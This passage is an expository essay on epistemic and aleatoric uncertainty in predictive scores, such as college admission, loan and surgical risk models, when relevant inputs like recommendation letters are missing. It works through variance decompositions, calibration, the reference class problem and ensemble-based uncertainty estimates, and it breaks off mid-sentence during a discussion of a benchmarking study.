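# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in predictive scores when important information is missing

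## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and what can be missing from a model?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data, a better model or further facts could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, and it remains however much anyone knows. The distinction is old in probability theory and engineering. It also applies to the statistical models now commonly used to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, recover from an operation, appear at trial or win a college place. These estimates usually rest on an incomplete record of the person. Their uncertainty is partly epistemic, because the model lacks relevant facts, and partly aleatoric, because the outcome also depends on chance.

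### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) compares a future coin flip, the standard example of chance, with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer, as they would for each side of the coin. A dictionary would settle the question about the word, which means "head", but no reference work gives the result of the next flip.

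Uncertainty about a coin flip changes from aleatoric (due to chance) to epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) once the coin lands. The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes how he demonstrates this in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He asks someone for the probability of heads and hears "50–50", then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before they repeat the same number. The result is already fixed by then, and the person is uncertain only because they haven't seen it.

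Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. Ten flips give an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a thousand flips cut that to about 1.6. The extra flips remove most of the epistemic uncertainty but don't reduce the aleatoric uncertainty about the next flip. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if the coin is fair, the right forecast stays at 50% however many flips one sees.

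Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, give the example of the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan. When Barack Obama ordered it, he put the odds that Osama bin Laden was there at 55 to 45. He was uncertain because he lacked information about a fact. Even with bin Laden in the compound, the raid might have failed because a machine broke down or a guard was awake, and better intelligence about the target would not have removed that risk. Fox and Ulkumen also show that the same confidence can lead to different probabilities in the two cases. A person who is confident that France is slightly larger than Spain should put the probability near 100%, but a person equally confident that Norway's football team is slightly stronger than Sweden's might give Norway only a 60% chance of winning a particular match.

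### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" (or "aleatory") comes from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The two ideas are nearly as old as probability theory. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, which is a problem about chance. Soon afterwards Pascal treated belief in God as a wager on something that is either true or not.

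Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) trace the later history of the two words in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. The philosopher Ian Hacking used them in 1975 to distinguish probability as a stable frequency from probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts then applied them to the uncertainty in their models, and machine learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s. For example, in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) applied them to neural networks that label the parts of a street scene. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model that enough data would remove.

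That definition is narrower than the older one, in which risk analysts also counted additional variables and expert judgement as knowledge. Gruber and colleagues note that researchers who work with very flexible neural networks often assume that only the right parameter settings remain to be learned, and that more training cases will supply them. This assumption leaves out a lot when scores are about people. For example, if a college's data doesn't include recommendation letters, adding ten thousand past applicants won't add the contents of those letters. Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty such a gap creates, partly because any claim that an outcome is unpredictable depends on the information one assumes, as Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*.

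### What a predictive model does

A predictive model needs inputs, a target and past cases. The inputs are facts about a person, such as grades, blood pressure or past payments. The target is the outcome to be predicted. The past cases are people whose inputs and outcome are both already known. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) examines a task in which the inputs were 12,942 survey responses about American children from birth to age nine. The target was each child's grade point average at 15, and there were 2,121 past cases. A training procedure searches for a rule that turns inputs into predictions with a small average error on the past cases. The user then applies that rule to a new person whose outcome is unknown.

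When the target is a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction usually takes the form of a probability. This is the person's score, though some users turn it into a rank or a decile first. In symbols, a model with inputs *x* and target *Y* produces a score

*s(x)* ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

which is an estimate of the share of people with those inputs who have the outcome. The reason is simple. Two people with identical inputs are indistinguishable to the model, so they get the same score, and the best single number for a group is its average. Suppose that 1,000 past borrowers had the same recorded inputs and 80 of them defaulted. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. A score of 8% then gives an average squared error of 0.0736, while a score of 0% gives 0.08 and a score of 20% gives 0.088. Yet 8% describes none of these borrowers individually, since each one either defaulted or repaid.

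Real data seldom contain 1,000 people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that if each of the 12,942 inputs in the children's study had only two possible values, there would be more possible records than atoms in the universe. A model therefore has to estimate its score from people with similar records, and the score can differ from the true rate among people with the same inputs. So we can be uncertain about the score as well as about the outcome it predicts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from little data.

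### Calibration

Checking a probability requires many outcomes. Rain after a forecast of 70% does not make the forecast right or wrong, but we can collect all the days with that forecast and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Scores are calibrated when they match observed rates in this way, so that among people with a score of *p*, a share *p* have the outcome.

Few people have exactly the same score, so analysts usually group people with similar scores into pools. The table shows invented figures for a college that admits about half of its applicants, who are divided into ten pools of 200.

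| Pool | Scores in the pool | Average score | Admissions expected | Admissions observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10% | 5% | 10 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 15% | 30 | 28 | 14% |
| 3 | 20–30% | 25% | 50 | 53 | 26.5% |
| 4 | 30–40% | 35% | 70 | 69 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 40–50% | 45% | 90 | 92 | 46% |
| 6 | 50–60% | 55% | 110 | 107 | 53.5% |
| 7 | 60–70% | 65% | 130 | 128 | 64% |
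| 8 | 70–80% | 75% | 150 | 129 | 64.5% |
| 9 | 80–90% | 85% | 170 | 168 | 84% |
| 10 | 90–100% | 95% | 190 | 191 | 95.5% |

The college admitted about as many applicants as the scores implied in nine of the pools, but 21 fewer in pool 8. Luck alone typically moves the count in a pool of that size by about 6, so scores in the seventies are probably too high.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave all 2,000 applicants a score of 49% would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help tell them apart. *As good as it gets?* cites a definition under which an outcome is predictable only if the probabilities are well calibrated and the spread of possible outcomes is not too broad.

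Calibration also doesn't show where the remaining uncertainty comes from. In pool 6, for example, the college admitted 107 of 200 applicants, and the table would have the same row under two different explanations. Every applicant may have had about a 54% chance, with the result depending on which officer read the file and how tired that officer was. Or 107 applicants may have had letters that made admission certain, while the other 93 had letters that ruled it out.

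### Four ways information can be missing

**An input can be missing for everyone.** A college may train its model on grades, test results and activities, but keep the recommendation letters that admissions officers read in a separate system. The letters are then missing from every applicant's record in the data. Statisticians call this an omitted variable. Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the families in the children's study, give the example of a girl they call Lola. An elderly neighbour got her ready for school while her mother was caught up in dangerous illegal activities, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. The survey did not record this help. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and Lola reported 3.75. The help may explain the difference, but one case is not enough to prove it.

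**A value can be absent for one person.** A hospital's model might use a kidney test that most patients have had but that nobody ordered for one patient. Survey researchers call such a blank "item nonresponse". If the model requires the value, someone has to fill in an estimate (imputation) before it can produce a score. Gruber and colleagues warn that people with missing values tend to differ from people without them. For instance, doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so a missing test may be a sign of better health.

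**A fact can be measured too coarsely.** A lender's file may record only that a borrower missed a payment in the past year. The model then receives the same input for a borrower who paid two days late and one who stopped paying for five months. In the children's study, the survey asked how close each child felt to their mother. A girl with the pseudonym Hennessey chose the lowest of the four answers, "not very close", but her situation was much worse than that answer suggests. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25. As Gruber and colleagues explain, an input measured with enough error is little different from an omitted one.

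**An event that affects the outcome may not have happened when the prediction is made.** A borrower might take out a loan in March and lose their job in October. Among the interviewed families, a boy called Charles did well at an online school except in the one term for which the study recorded his grades. He spent that term in the basement, often playing video games, and reported grades of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. No survey at age nine could have included this. Such events are more likely over longer intervals, and Yan and Rahal observe that it is easier to predict a person's vote at the next election than their vote two elections later.

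A missing input is a relevant fact that already exists when the model makes its prediction, so a future event is not, strictly speaking, a missing input. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the borrower's employer had decided on the layoffs by March, that decision was a relevant fact that the lender lacked. Similarly, a patient's private intention to stop taking a prescribed drug exists before the patient stops.

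### Why the difference matters for a decision

If somebody has to decide at once, the source of the uncertainty may make no difference, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to those who would use a single probability. The source matters when the decision can wait. Suppose two patients are considering the same operation, and each has a score of 20% for a serious complication. The first has never had a heart scan. The second has had every relevant test, and the only remaining uncertainty is how the body will respond on the day. The surgeon can send the first patient for a scan and decide afterwards. Waiting would bring no new information about the second, so patient and surgeon have to choose with the risk at 20%.

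A lender can plan for defaults that are due to chance, even though it can't predict them individually. If it has 1,000 borrowers whose true risk is 8%, it can expect about 80 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 9 if the defaults are independent, and can set its interest rate accordingly. Asking these borrowers for more documents would not remove that risk. But if an applicant's file is nearly empty, a few bank statements might change the score a great deal, and a refusal based on the first score could be an easily avoided mistake.

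How the missing fact can be used in the decision depends on whether the model was trained with that kind of information. The surgeon's model can use the scan result if its training inputs included scans. A model trained without recommendation letters can't use one directly, so a person has to weigh the letter, or the college has to collect letters for past applicants and retrain the model.

The National Academies recommend gathering more information when uncertainty is epistemic, if there is time and the cost is not prohibitive, but they add that better information sometimes increases uncertainty. For example, the heart scan could move the first patient from 20% to 45%, which is closer to even odds. The surgeon would then be less sure of the outcome but have better grounds for advising against the operation.

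## Is the uncertainty caused by a missing input epistemic or aleatoric?

When a college's model lacks applicants' recommendation letters, whether the resulting uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on whether the model's inputs are treated as fixed. If they are, the uncertainty looks aleatoric, because data on more past applicants won't reduce it. It looks epistemic if the college can add the letters, because the missing knowledge could then be filled in. People who disagree about the label can still agree on how much of the uncertainty comes from the missing letters, because that amount can be calculated.

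### Splitting the variance

Let *x* be the inputs the model has, *z* the missing input, and *Y* the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for refusal). The variance of *Y* is its average squared distance from its mean. If the probability of admission is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

Write *s* for the admission rate among applicants with inputs *x*, and *p*(*z*) for the rate among those who also share the same *z*. An applicant's distance from *s* then has two parts:

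*Y* − *s* = (*Y* − *p*(*z*)) + (*p*(*z*) − *s*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Now average over all applicants with inputs *x*. The product averages to zero, because among applicants with the same *z* the quantity *p*(*z*) − *s* is constant and *Y* − *p*(*z*) averages to zero. The two squares remain, and they give what statisticians call the law of total variance:

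Var(*Y* | *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *x*, *z*) | *x*] + Var(E[*Y* | *x*, *z*] | *x*).

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about an applicant when only *x* is known. The first term on the right is the average variance that would remain if *z* were known too. The second term measures how much the admission rate varies with *z*, which is the part due to the missing input.

Suppose a group of applicants have identical inputs and a score of 0.30. Of these, 40% have a strong letter, and the college admits them at a rate of 0.60. The other 60% have a weak letter, and the college admits them at a rate of 0.10.

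| Letter | Share of applicants | Admission rate | Variance once the letter is known | Squared distance of the rate from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 60% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The total variance is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The letter accounts for 0.06 of this, or a little under 30% of the uncertainty. The other 0.15 would remain after someone had read it.

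These are averages, and as Gruber and colleagues point out, individual applicants can differ from them. Reading a weak letter lowers the variance from 0.21 to 0.09, but reading a strong one raises it to 0.24, because 60% is closer to an even chance than 30% is. They add that the two terms of the split are hard to treat as separate when the outcome is yes-or-no. A single probability determines both the mean and the variance, so a missing input that changes the admission rate will usually also change the remaining uncertainty.

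The remaining 0.15 is not necessarily chance, since inputs other than the letter may be missing too. Suppose that half of the applicants with strong letters also wrote an excellent essay and had a 90% chance of admission, while the other half had a 30% chance. By the same formula, the essay would then account for another 0.036 of the variance, leaving 0.114. Interviews, the admissions officer's mood and other inputs could account for more. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die throw. If nobody measures anything about the throw, all the uncertainty is aleatoric, but someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity would have none.

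The split also assumes that the model has learned the rate of 0.30 correctly. If the model gives a score of 0.27 instead, its expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.03², or 0.2109. The gap between 0.27 and 0.30 is the learning error. Data on more past applicants would tend to shrink this gap but would not change the 0.21, which is the irreducible error, meaning the error left when the inputs are fixed and learning is perfect. The irreducible error includes the 0.06 that an admissions officer could remove by opening an envelope.

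Adding the letter to the model gives it more to learn from the same data. With 100 past applicants who share the same inputs, the college can estimate their admission rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If it divides them by letter, only 40 have strong letters, and the standard error for that group is about 7.7 points. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as a general pattern, in which an extra input reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty until more data arrive.

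### Two pools with the same admission rate

We cannot work out the variance split from scores and outcomes alone, without knowing the letters. For example, in two imaginary pools of applicants, every applicant has a score of 90%, and the college admits 90% of each pool.

In the sorted pool, nine applicants in ten have letters that make admission certain, and one in ten has a letter that rules it out. In the lottery pool, every applicant has a 90% chance, and no letter or other fact would make the prediction more accurate. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) uses the extreme case of the sorted pool to explain why a score describes a pool better than it describes an applicant.

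The total variance is 0.09 in both pools, but the missing letter accounts for all of it in the sorted pool and none of it in the lottery pool.

A calibration plot shows each pool's average score on one axis and its observed admission rate on the other. Both pools appear at the same point, 90% and 90%. Collecting more results doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose each pool receives 200 applicants a year, drawn independently from a large population. The lottery pool averages 180 admissions, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. The sorted pool has the same average and standard deviation, because the number of applicants with a good letter varies from year to year in the same way as lottery admissions. Any test that uses only the scores and outcomes, including a test of accuracy, will give the same results for both pools.

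Other evidence could distinguish the two pools. Somebody could read the letters, or the college could ask a second committee to decide the same files independently. The two committees would agree on every applicant in the sorted pool, but on only 82% of those in the lottery pool (81% whom both admit and 1% whom both refuse).

Reading the files would let an admissions officer identify everyone who should be refused in the sorted pool, but nobody in the lottery pool. Doctors have the same difficulty with risk scores. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) stresses that good calibration does not show how uncertain one patient's estimate is.

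### Competing definitions

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about the safety of engineered structures in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, leave the label to the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. One argument for this view is that the labels then show which uncertainties further work might reduce.

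Their more important argument concerns events that share an unknown cause. Suppose 20 applicants from one school each have a score of 0.30, and the missing fact is whether the admissions office trusts that school's grades. There is a 40% chance that it does. If it does, it admits each applicant with probability 0.60, and if not, with probability 0.10. The variance for any one applicant is 0.21, as in the example of the letters, and the expected number of admissions is 6. But the missing fact is now common to all 20 applicants, so the college will probably admit either about 12 of them or about 2. The standard deviation of the number admitted is about 5.2, compared with about 2 if the applicants' results were independent. An analyst who treated all of the variance as independent between applicants would badly underestimate the chance of an extreme result. In engineering, the equivalent mistake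 is to treat the parts of a bridge as failing independently when one unknown property of the steel affects them all.

The weakness of this view is that the label can depend on a college's budget and on timing. A college that considered its letters too expensive to digitise could call the uncertainty from omitting them aleatoric, even though it had the letters. A college can ask for a missing letter in January but perhaps not on the day in April when it announces its decisions, so the same uncertainty would change from epistemic to aleatoric.

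Hüllermeier and Waegeman tie the label to the mathematical setting instead of the modeller's plans. The setting consists of the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the class of models under consideration and the probability distribution that generates the cases. Two analysts who agree on all of these must agree on what is aleatoric, even if their budgets differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap when plotted on one input but separate completely when a second is added. The overlap causes aleatoric uncertainty only in the setting with one input. Similarly, the letter's 0.06 is aleatoric for a model restricted to grades, tests and activities, and it stops being aleatoric once the college adds letters. The rule is precise, but it doesn't determine which setting to use, and an applicant with an excellent letter has little reason to accept one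 that excludes letters.

Gruber and colleagues question the whole division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They define aleatoric uncertainty strictly, as Var(*Y* | *x*), and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Under this definition, all 0.21 is aleatoric. But if we take the model that includes the letter as the standard, only 0.15 is aleatoric, and the other 0.06 is an average squared bias, which is epistemic. Since both calculations are correct, Gruber and colleagues conclude that a missing variable is a source of uncertainty in its own right and does not fit neatly under either label. They also note that the classification is still open when an organisation designs its data collection. For example, a college drawing up a new application form can still decide whether the effect of letters will be part of its model's irreducible error.

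Even when no input is missing, researchers use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in incompatible ways. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists nine approaches and shows that some contradict each other. In its simplest example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one that gives an outcome a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible, because the learner has excluded all but two. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the case in question, which the example does not specify.

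"Irreducible" is just as ambiguous. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains even with unlimited data. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model could. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels and stating exactly which uncertainty one means and what one wants to do about it.

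Many researchers follow Kendall and Gal in defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and they measure it by mutual information, which is how much learning a hidden fact would tell us about the outcome. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition and this measure are inconsistent, by constructing a case in which they disagree. An admissions version of the case is a college that has so far considered only domestic applicants and has decided each one by a fair coin flip. It has also adopted a rule to admit either all foreign applicants or none, and outsiders consider the two equally likely. Learning the rule would settle the result for a foreign applicant, so all the uncertainty about that result is epistemic when measured by mutual information. Yet a million more domestic cases would reveal nothing about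 the rule, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic under the training-data definition, even though a single decision about a foreign applicant would remove it.

Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The letter's 0.06 resembles the third kind, although Young's hidden rule is a single fact about the college, whereas each applicant has a different letter. In both cases, more of the usual records would not help, but a small amount of other information would be decisive. Recalibrating the scores would not help either, because a model that gave every foreign applicant 50% would already be perfectly calibrated against the probabilities in the example.

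One could object that practitioners use "reducible" loosely, to mean reducible by some kind of data, but Young replies that their systems apply the definition literally. For instance, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source. The reply is persuasive in the case of institutions that score people. A college told only that its model had "high epistemic uncertainty" might buy ten more years of old records when it needed to scan this year's letters.

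In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing both labels. They argue that researchers want to describe more things than two words can cover, including how unsure a model is, how much more data would help, how well the model performs and how widely the outcomes vary. They start instead from a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action would be under each outcome. Uncertainty is then the loss that a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best given current beliefs. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, this expected loss equals the variance. With a different loss, it can equal entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in information theory.

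The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which the expected loss would fall after learning from new data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for acquiring data. The same calculation applies to a missing letter. With squared error, the uncertainty about an applicant with a score of 0.30 is 0.21, and a policy of reading letters reduces it to 0.15 on average. Suppose instead that a scholarship office has to guess whether each of these applicants will be admitted, and that all wrong guesses are equally bad. Without the letters, it always guesses refusal and is wrong for 30% of applicants. With them, it guesses admission for applicants with strong letters and is wrong for 22%, so reading the letters lowers its error rate by 8 percentage points. If the admission rates were 0.45 with a strong letter and 0.20 with a weak one, the average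 would still be 0.30, but the office would guess refusal in every case, so the letters would not lower its error rate. Reading them would still reduce the expected squared error by 0.015.

This approach gives a definite answer where the two labels do not, but only if the question is specified precisely. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know what the loss should be, and that the benefit of future data usually has to be estimated from the model's own simulation of those data. They also warn that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that judging this requires a comparison with outside evidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) accepts the criticism of the two labels but builds that comparison into the measure of risk itself, as a bias term next to the terms for uncertainty.

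### The reference class problem

All these definitions take some probability as given, such as the 0.30 for an applicant whose letter is unread, but there is an older problem of how to choose that number. Suppose an applicant attends a small rural school and has won a national mathematics prize. The college has admitted 15% of applicants from rural schools and 50% of prize winners, but no earlier applicant belonged to both groups, so the records do not show which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group whose rate we apply to an individual.

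Using the narrowest group available does not determine a single probability, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Their example is a life insurer that wants to know the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year. If the insurer includes only people identical to Alice in every way, it has no past cases. It must therefore include people who differ from her in some respects, and it can choose those respects in many ways that lead to different death rates. Training a model in effect automates this choice rather than avoiding it.

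In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the same question for a man called Sam. An analyst can select some of Sam's characteristics, find the death rate among people who share them, and assign that rate to Sam. Dawid calls the result an "individualized risk" and asks whether it can also count as Sam's individual risk, given that it depends on which characteristics the analyst chose.

In the letters example, a model without letters gives every applicant in the group 30%, and the college admits 30% of them. A model with letters gives 60% to some and 10% to others, and the college admits 60% and 10% of those two groups. Both models are perfectly calibrated, yet an applicant with a strong letter gets 30% from the first and 60% from the second. In medicine, Stern (2010) similarly argues in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods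 using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, and that there is no unique way to distribute a population's total risk among its members.

Analysts still have choices to make after fixing the list of inputs. Barreñada and colleagues, who state that "truly individual risks do not exist", trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They kept the same six inputs but varied the training sample, the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the patients. The models generally performed well. Yet even with training samples of 10,000 synthetic patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for one real patient spanned 39 percentage points on average and 99 points in the worst case. Some of this spread reflects modelling choices that a better analyst might avoid. Some of it reflects the reference class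 problem, since Barreñada and colleagues drew their training patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö, and a patient's hospital is another group the patient belongs to.

Some philosophers have hoped to avoid the reference class problem by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief rather than a property of the event. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the problem remains, because a reasonable person still has to decide which facts should determine the belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that it is not really a problem, because different methods of prediction are calibrated on different sets of cases and users can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This is useful to an insurer or a college, which can say what those sets are. It helps the prize-winning applicant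 less, because the applicant and the college may care about different sets.

Predicting for many people at once makes the problem smaller. The problem is closely related to predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different scores. Both arise because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains, we can measure the average outcome in a large group but not the probability for one individual. Roth and Tolbert show that group averages are enough to settle large disagreements between models. Suppose two models differ by at least 10 percentage points on thousands of applicants. The analyst takes those whom the first model scores higher than the second does and observes how many the college admits. The models' average scores for this group are at least 10 points apart, so the observed admission rate can match at most one of them. The analyst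 corrects the model that is wrong and repeats this until few such disagreements remain.

If the analyst has the letters and can identify the applicants with strong ones, this procedure would quickly show that the model without letters is wrong about that group. It can't do so if nobody has recorded the letters. Two models trained on the same incomplete records could both predict 30%, and their agreement would not be evidence that the letters don't matter. The procedure also doesn't settle a disagreement about one person, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, because there is no large group to check.

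It is therefore doubtful that a person has one true probability, and nobody needs one to use a score. If the world is deterministic, the probability given every fact is either 0 or 1. If it isn't, that probability may lie in between, as it does for the applicants in the lottery pool. A record of scores and outcomes cannot show which is the case. It can show the admission rate among people with certain recorded inputs, which is all that a score estimates. An admissions officer who reads the letter moves the applicant to a smaller group with a different rate, rather than correcting a mistake about the applicant's true chance.

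### Naming the source

The uncertainty from a missing input is epistemic in the older, broader sense of the word. It is also part of the irreducible error of any model whose inputs are fixed. Both are true of the letter's 0.06, so a reader can't tell from either label alone what to do about it. It is clearer to name the source of the uncertainty and who could remove it, as the table does for an admissions score.

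| Source of the uncertainty | Example | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning error | The score is 27%, but the true rate among applicants with the same inputs is 30% | The analyst, with more past applicants or a better model |
| Input missing for everyone | The model has no recommendation letters | An officer, by reading this applicant's letter, or the college, by adding letters to its data and retraining |
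| Value absent for one person | An applicant's test result never arrived | The applicant or the school, by sending it |
| Input measured too coarsely | The form records "plays an instrument" for both a beginner and a prize winner | The people who design the form, by asking for more detail |
| Later event | The college cuts its intake after the model has produced the scores | Nobody at the time of scoring, unless the cut was already planned |
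| Chance in the decision | The result depends on how tired the officer is | Nobody by learning more about the applicant, though the college could have two officers read each file |

The answer can differ between people. An admissions officer can open the letter in a minute, but a researcher with only the college's anonymised data cannot open it.

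## How are the two kinds estimated, and do the estimates detect a missing input?

Analysts usually estimate the two kinds of uncertainty by building several models for the same task. They treat disagreement between the models' scores as epistemic uncertainty and the uncertainty left within a typical model as aleatoric. This method works poorly when an input is missing. If none of the models has the recommendation letters, for example, the letters cannot make the scores differ, so the effect of the letters is included in the aleatoric estimate. Detecting a missing input requires other evidence, such as a second decision on the same file.

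### From several models to two numbers

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. To build a "deep ensemble", an analyst trains a neural network perhaps five or ten times on the same past cases. Each run starts from different random parameters and goes through the cases in a different random order, so the trained networks differ slightly. The analyst then enters a new applicant's inputs into every network and collects the scores.

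A Bayesian model produces a similar list of scores. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible parameter settings, and updates it with Bayes' rule so that settings that fit the past cases become more probable. The analyst then draws settings at random from the updated distribution, called the posterior, and each draw gives the applicant a score. Calculating the exact posterior for a large neural network requires too much computation, so analysts approximate it. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with different parts switched off at random.

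Consider again the group of applicants whose admission rate is 0.30, made up of 0.60 for those with strong letters and 0.10 for those with weak ones. Suppose that five models without letters give an applicant from this group scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32. The law of total variance, which split the uncertainty by letter in the earlier example, can also split it by model. If *p* is the score from a model picked at random, then

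total variance = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*).

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the scores is the epistemic estimate.

| Model | Score *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Squared distance from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.2016 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.2059 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.2139 | 0.0001 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.2176 | 0.0004 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.2098 | 0.0002 |

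The epistemic estimate is 0.0002 and the aleatoric estimate is 0.2098, and they add up to 0.21, as they should. But the letter accounts for 0.06, which is 300 times the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate includes this 0.06, so a reader would mistake it for chance.

For yes-or-no outcomes and other classifications, researchers more often use entropy. The entropy of a score *p*, in bits, is

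*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average score, the aleatoric estimate is the average entropy of the models' individual scores, and the epistemic estimate is the difference between them. This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. For the five scores, the total is 0.8813 bits, the aleatoric estimate is 0.8806 and the epistemic estimate is 0.0007. Reading the letter would remove about 0.21 bits on average, far more than the epistemic estimate, and changing the measure of uncertainty does not fix this mismatch.

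The epistemic estimate can be large when the models lack past cases to learn from. Suppose another applicant comes from a country that has sent the college very few applicants, and the five scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.60. The average and total variance are still 0.30 and 0.21, but the epistemic estimate is 0.047 and the aleatoric estimate is 0.163. *JUCAL* (2026), which introduces a method for adjusting the two estimates separately, compares this kind of disagreement to several doctors giving contradictory diagnoses. Records of more applicants from that country would probably bring the scores closer together.

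### Why more past cases don't help

In the example, no model without the letters as input can get its expected squared error below 0.21. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), which concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's computers, calls the part of such a limit that comes from unobserved inputs epistemic. But an ensemble trained without those inputs would include that part in its aleatoric estimate.

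More past cases only bring the models closer to the limit. With 10,000 past applicants who share the same inputs, the standard error of their admission rate is about half a percentage point, so models trained on separate samples of that size would nearly all give scores between 0.29 and 0.31. The epistemic estimate would fall to about 0.00002, and the aleatoric estimate would rise to almost 0.21. Collecting more records therefore makes the remaining uncertainty look more like pure chance.

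This result is correct under Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition, but an admissions officer would be wrong to conclude from a high aleatoric estimate that nothing more can be learned about the applicant.

### Do the two numbers measure different things?

Evidence also suggests that the two estimates often fail to separate even the kinds of uncertainty they were designed for. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. For each method, they used the entropy decomposition to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the photographs in the same order and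 0 if the orders are unrelated.

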